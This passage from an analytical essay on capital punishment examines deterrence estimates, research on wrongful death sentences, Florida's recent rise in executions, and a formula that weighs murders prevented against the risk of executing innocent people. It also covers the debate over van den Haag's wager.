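Zheng, Land and Teske, in *Short-Term Effects of Executions on Homicides*, asked whether executions in Texas prevent murders or only delay them. According to an abstract collected by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which supports the death penalty, in one model each execution is followed by about 2.5 fewer homicides. In another, which allows for murders being delayed by a few months, the reduction over a year is only about 0.5. These figures are more believable than the estimate of eighteen, but they share weaknesses that the National Research Council found in similar studies.

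Experts also disagree. In a later review, *Estimating the Impact of the Death Penalty on Murder*, Donohue and Wolfers quote the economist Gary Becker, who thought most of the evidence pointed to deterrence. They also cite a 1995 survey of American police chiefs and sheriffs, in which only 26% thought the death penalty significantly reduces homicides.

### How many condemned people are innocent

*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates how many people sentenced to death are innocent. Innocent prisoners are hard to count because a court that could identify them wouldn't have convicted them. But lawyers and judges examine death sentences far more closely than other cases, so they find more of the mistakes. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of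 known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, won exoneration in proceedings that began by the end of that period. This percentage underestimates how many were innocent, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and 36% had moved to ordinary prisons, usually after a court reduced their sentences to life. Once a prisoner no longer faces execution, most of the people searching for mistakes in his case stop. Gross and colleagues found that his chance of exoneration falls to about an eighth of what it was.

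They therefore estimated how many prisoners would be exonerated if everyone stayed on death row. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose a state condemns 100 people and exonerates two of them in the first ten years. It then moves 48 to ordinary prisons, which leaves 50 on death row, and exonerates one of those in the next ten years. Only 3% of the original 100 have been exonerated. But the state exonerated 2% of the prisoners on death row in each decade. At that rate, if all of them had stayed, it would have exonerated two in the first decade and about two of the remaining 98 in the second, for a total of about 4%.

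With the real figures, the estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which is probably false. Gross and colleagues think courts and governors are more likely to spare someone whose guilt they doubt, and less likely to let his execution go ahead. Correcting for both effects would probably raise the estimate, because 2,675 people had moved to ordinary prisons, while states had executed only 943.

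Some exonerated prisoners may be guilty. If one in ten were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the method also counts as guilty all 216 prisoners who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated. Gross and colleagues therefore regard 4.1% as conservative.

The share of executed people who were innocent is probably below 4.1%, because the scrutiny that uncovers mistakes also saves many innocent people from execution. At 4.1%, states would have executed more than 50 innocent people in 35 years, and Gross and colleagues don't believe that happened. They do think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. By early 2014, 143 people sentenced to death since 1973 had been exonerated, about one for every nine executions. The total reached 200 in 2024.

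### Florida's forty executions

The more people a state executes, the more likely it is to kill someone innocent, and Florida now executes far more people than it used to. On 1 December 2026 it executed Ricardo Gonzalez for killing a police officer during a bank robbery in 1992. This was the state's 21st execution of 2026, according to *Florida carries out 21st execution in a record-setting year* (Fischer and Boone, 2026). *Florida executes the 40th person on death row* (Perry, 2026) counts 40 since January 2025, so there were 19 in 2025. Figures in *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) imply that Florida carried out only 15 in the nine years before 2025.

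The Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026) reports that by 18 August, 13 of the country's 23 executions that year had been in Florida. The state has carried out eight more since, bringing the national total to at least 31.

KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026) reports that Thomas Overton, whom Florida executed on 19 November for a 1991 murder, denied his guilt in his final statement. Guilty people also deny their guilt, but if each of the 21 prisoners had a 1% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one was innocent would be about 19%. At 4% each, it would be about 58%.

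If each execution prevented eighteen murders, Florida's 40 executions since January 2025 would have prevented 720 murders. Researchers should be able to detect an effect that large by comparing Florida with similar states, so its sudden increase in executions may eventually be a better test than a moratorium in New Jersey.

### The sum

One formula can combine these facts with the different weights. Let d be the number of murders that an execution prevents compared with life imprisonment, including any the prisoner would have committed in prison, and let q be the chance that he is innocent. Let g be the weight of killing a guilty person and k the weight of killing an innocent one, both measured in deaths allowed. If k is 10, for example, killing one innocent person is as bad as letting ten people die.

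The state kills a guilty person with probability 1 − q and an innocent one with probability q. An execution therefore passes the test if

d > (1 − q)g + qk.

The right-hand side is the threshold for deterrence. Suppose q is 0.04, which is close to the estimate for death sentences but probably too high for executions. A plain consequentialist who counts every death equally sets g and k at 1, so the threshold is 0.96 + 0.04 = 1. Someone who agrees with Ross that murderers forfeit their right to life might set g at 0 and k at 10, which gives a threshold of 0.4. If killing anyone, guilty or innocent, is ten times as bad as letting someone die, the threshold is 9.6 + 0.4 = 10.

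If k is infinite, no number of prevented murders can justify an execution, because even a tiny chance of killing an innocent person has infinite weight. The same reasoning would forbid driving a car, so absolutists usually need some other rule for risks.

| View | Bar | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths count equally (g = k = 1) | 1 | Don't execute | Tie | Execute |
| Murderers forfeit their protection (g = 0, k = 10) | 0.4 | Don't execute | Execute | Execute |
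| Killing anyone is ten times worse than letting die (g = k = 10) | 10 | Don't execute | Don't execute | Execute |
| Killing anyone is a hundred times worse (g = k = 100) | 100 | Don't execute | Don't execute | Don't execute |
| Killing the innocent has infinite weight (k = ∞) | Infinite | Don't execute | Don't execute | Don't execute |
| Kant's duty to execute murderers | Ignores d | Execute | Execute | Execute |
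| Ban on all executions | Ignores d | Don't execute | Don't execute | Don't execute |

If executions prevent no murders, none of the finite weightings in the table supports them. This includes the weighting that gives a murderer's life no value, because the state would still risk killing an innocent person without saving anyone.

If each execution prevents eighteen murders, most of the finite views support the death penalty. Someone who gives no weight to killing the guilty could oppose it only by setting k at 450 or more, since 0.04 × 450 = 18. Refusing to kill one innocent person to save 400 others would not be enough for them to oppose it.

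With the Texas estimates, whether an execution is justified depends much more on the weights. If an execution prevents 2.5 murders, it exceeds the thresholds of 1 and 0.4 but not the higher ones. If it prevents 0.5, it is justified only on the view that murderers forfeit their protection, and someone with that view would oppose it if they raised k from 10 to 13.

Wrongful convictions should matter most to people who think murderers forfeit their protection. Cutting the error rate q from 4% to 1% lowers their bar from 0.4 to 0.1, but leaves the plain consequentialist's bar at 1. For the consequentialist, g and k are equal, so q makes no difference because a mistaken execution weighs as much as a correct one.

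Many opponents of the death penalty probably fall in between. They think killing a murderer is bad and killing an innocent person is much worse. With g at 5 and k at 50, the bar is 4.8 + 2 = 6.8. If courts never made mistakes, it would still be 5, so even perfect courts wouldn't persuade these people to support executions that each prevented three murders.

Kant's duty doesn't depend on d, but it does depend on q, because Kant also thought courts must punish only the guilty. His row in the table assumes that the court has convicted the right man, which a ban on all executions doesn't need to assume. An absolutist who protects only the innocent, but allows small risks, would first compare q with a cut-off. A cut-off of 1% would rule out an execution at q = 0.04, whatever the value of d, while a cut-off of 5% would not.

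The formula also leaves out money. California spends about $200 million a year on legal costs in capital cases. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, that sum is worth about 14 lives a year. A consequentialist should count those lives against the death penalty if the state could save them by spending the money on safety instead.

### Adding what murderers deserve

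Only half of the American supporters of the death penalty say that it deters serious crime, so many of them must value something else. Suppose that giving a murderer the death he deserves, instead of a life sentence, is worth r, measured in murders prevented. The state achieves this only if the prisoner is guilty, so an execution now passes if

d + (1 − q)r > (1 − q)g + qk.

A large enough r can justify executions even if they prevent no murders. If g is 0, k is 10 and q is 0.04, then r has to be more than 0.4 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.42. An r that high means that giving five murderers the deaths they deserve matters more than saving two people from murder.

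The more someone cares about innocent prisoners, the larger r has to be. With k at 100, r must be about 4.2, so executing one murderer who deserves it would matter more than preventing four murders. Few supporters of the death penalty would want to defend that conclusion.

A retributivist can refuse to put a number on desert. He might say, as Kant roughly did, that the state has a duty to give murderers what they deserve, and that this duty isn't a benefit to add to the lives saved. But he still has to decide how sure of guilt a court must be before it acts on the duty, and he can't decide that by appealing to how much the guilty deserve to die.

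### Betting on deterrence

Governments have to decide about executions without knowing d. Ernest van den Haag argued in 1969 that this uncertainty favours the death penalty. If the state executes murderers and executions don't deter, some murderers have died without saving anyone. If it spares them and executions would have deterred, innocent people have died. He thought innocent people's lives mattered much more than murderers', so the best bet was to execute.

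The American philosopher David Conway replied in *Capital Punishment and Deterrence* (1974) that the state would be giving up a life for certain in return for only a chance of saving others. The difference matters, but people often accept a certain loss for a chance of a larger gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each execution prevents eighteen murders and a 90% chance that it prevents none. On average it prevents 1.8, which is enough to justify execution for a plain consequentialist but not for someone who sets g and k at 10.

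If a murderer's life has no weight, Conway's objection no longer holds, because the certain death is not a loss. But van den Haag's description of the bet leaves out innocent prisoners. If executions don't deter, the state may also have killed some of them for nothing.

Reiman challenged the bet in *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty* by arguing that refusing to execute might also save innocent lives, because a state that gives up killing prisoners may gradually make its citizens less willing to kill. Executions might also encourage murder by making killing seem acceptable, a possibility researchers call the brutalisation effect. If an execution is as likely to cause eighteen murders as to prevent eighteen, d is zero on average and the state should not execute.

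Van den Haag could answer that deterrence is more likely than brutalisation because most people fear death more than prison. Reiman accepted that they do, but pointed out that a more frightening punishment doesn't necessarily deter more people. If a £100 fine already stops a driver from parking outside a fire station, raising it to £10,000 has no further effect on her. Life imprisonment may likewise deter everyone whom execution would. Reiman added that murderers in the United States already risk being shot by the police or their intended victims.

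These replies weaken the case for the bet, but they don't show that the state should never take it. Suppose someone thinks an execution has a 10% chance of preventing three murders, a 5% chance of causing three, and an 85% chance of doing neither. By her estimates, it prevents 0.15 murders on average. If she sets g at 0 and k at 10, the bar is 0.4 when the prisoner has a 4% chance of being innocent, so she should reject the bet. When the chance is 1%, the bar is 0.1, so she should take it.
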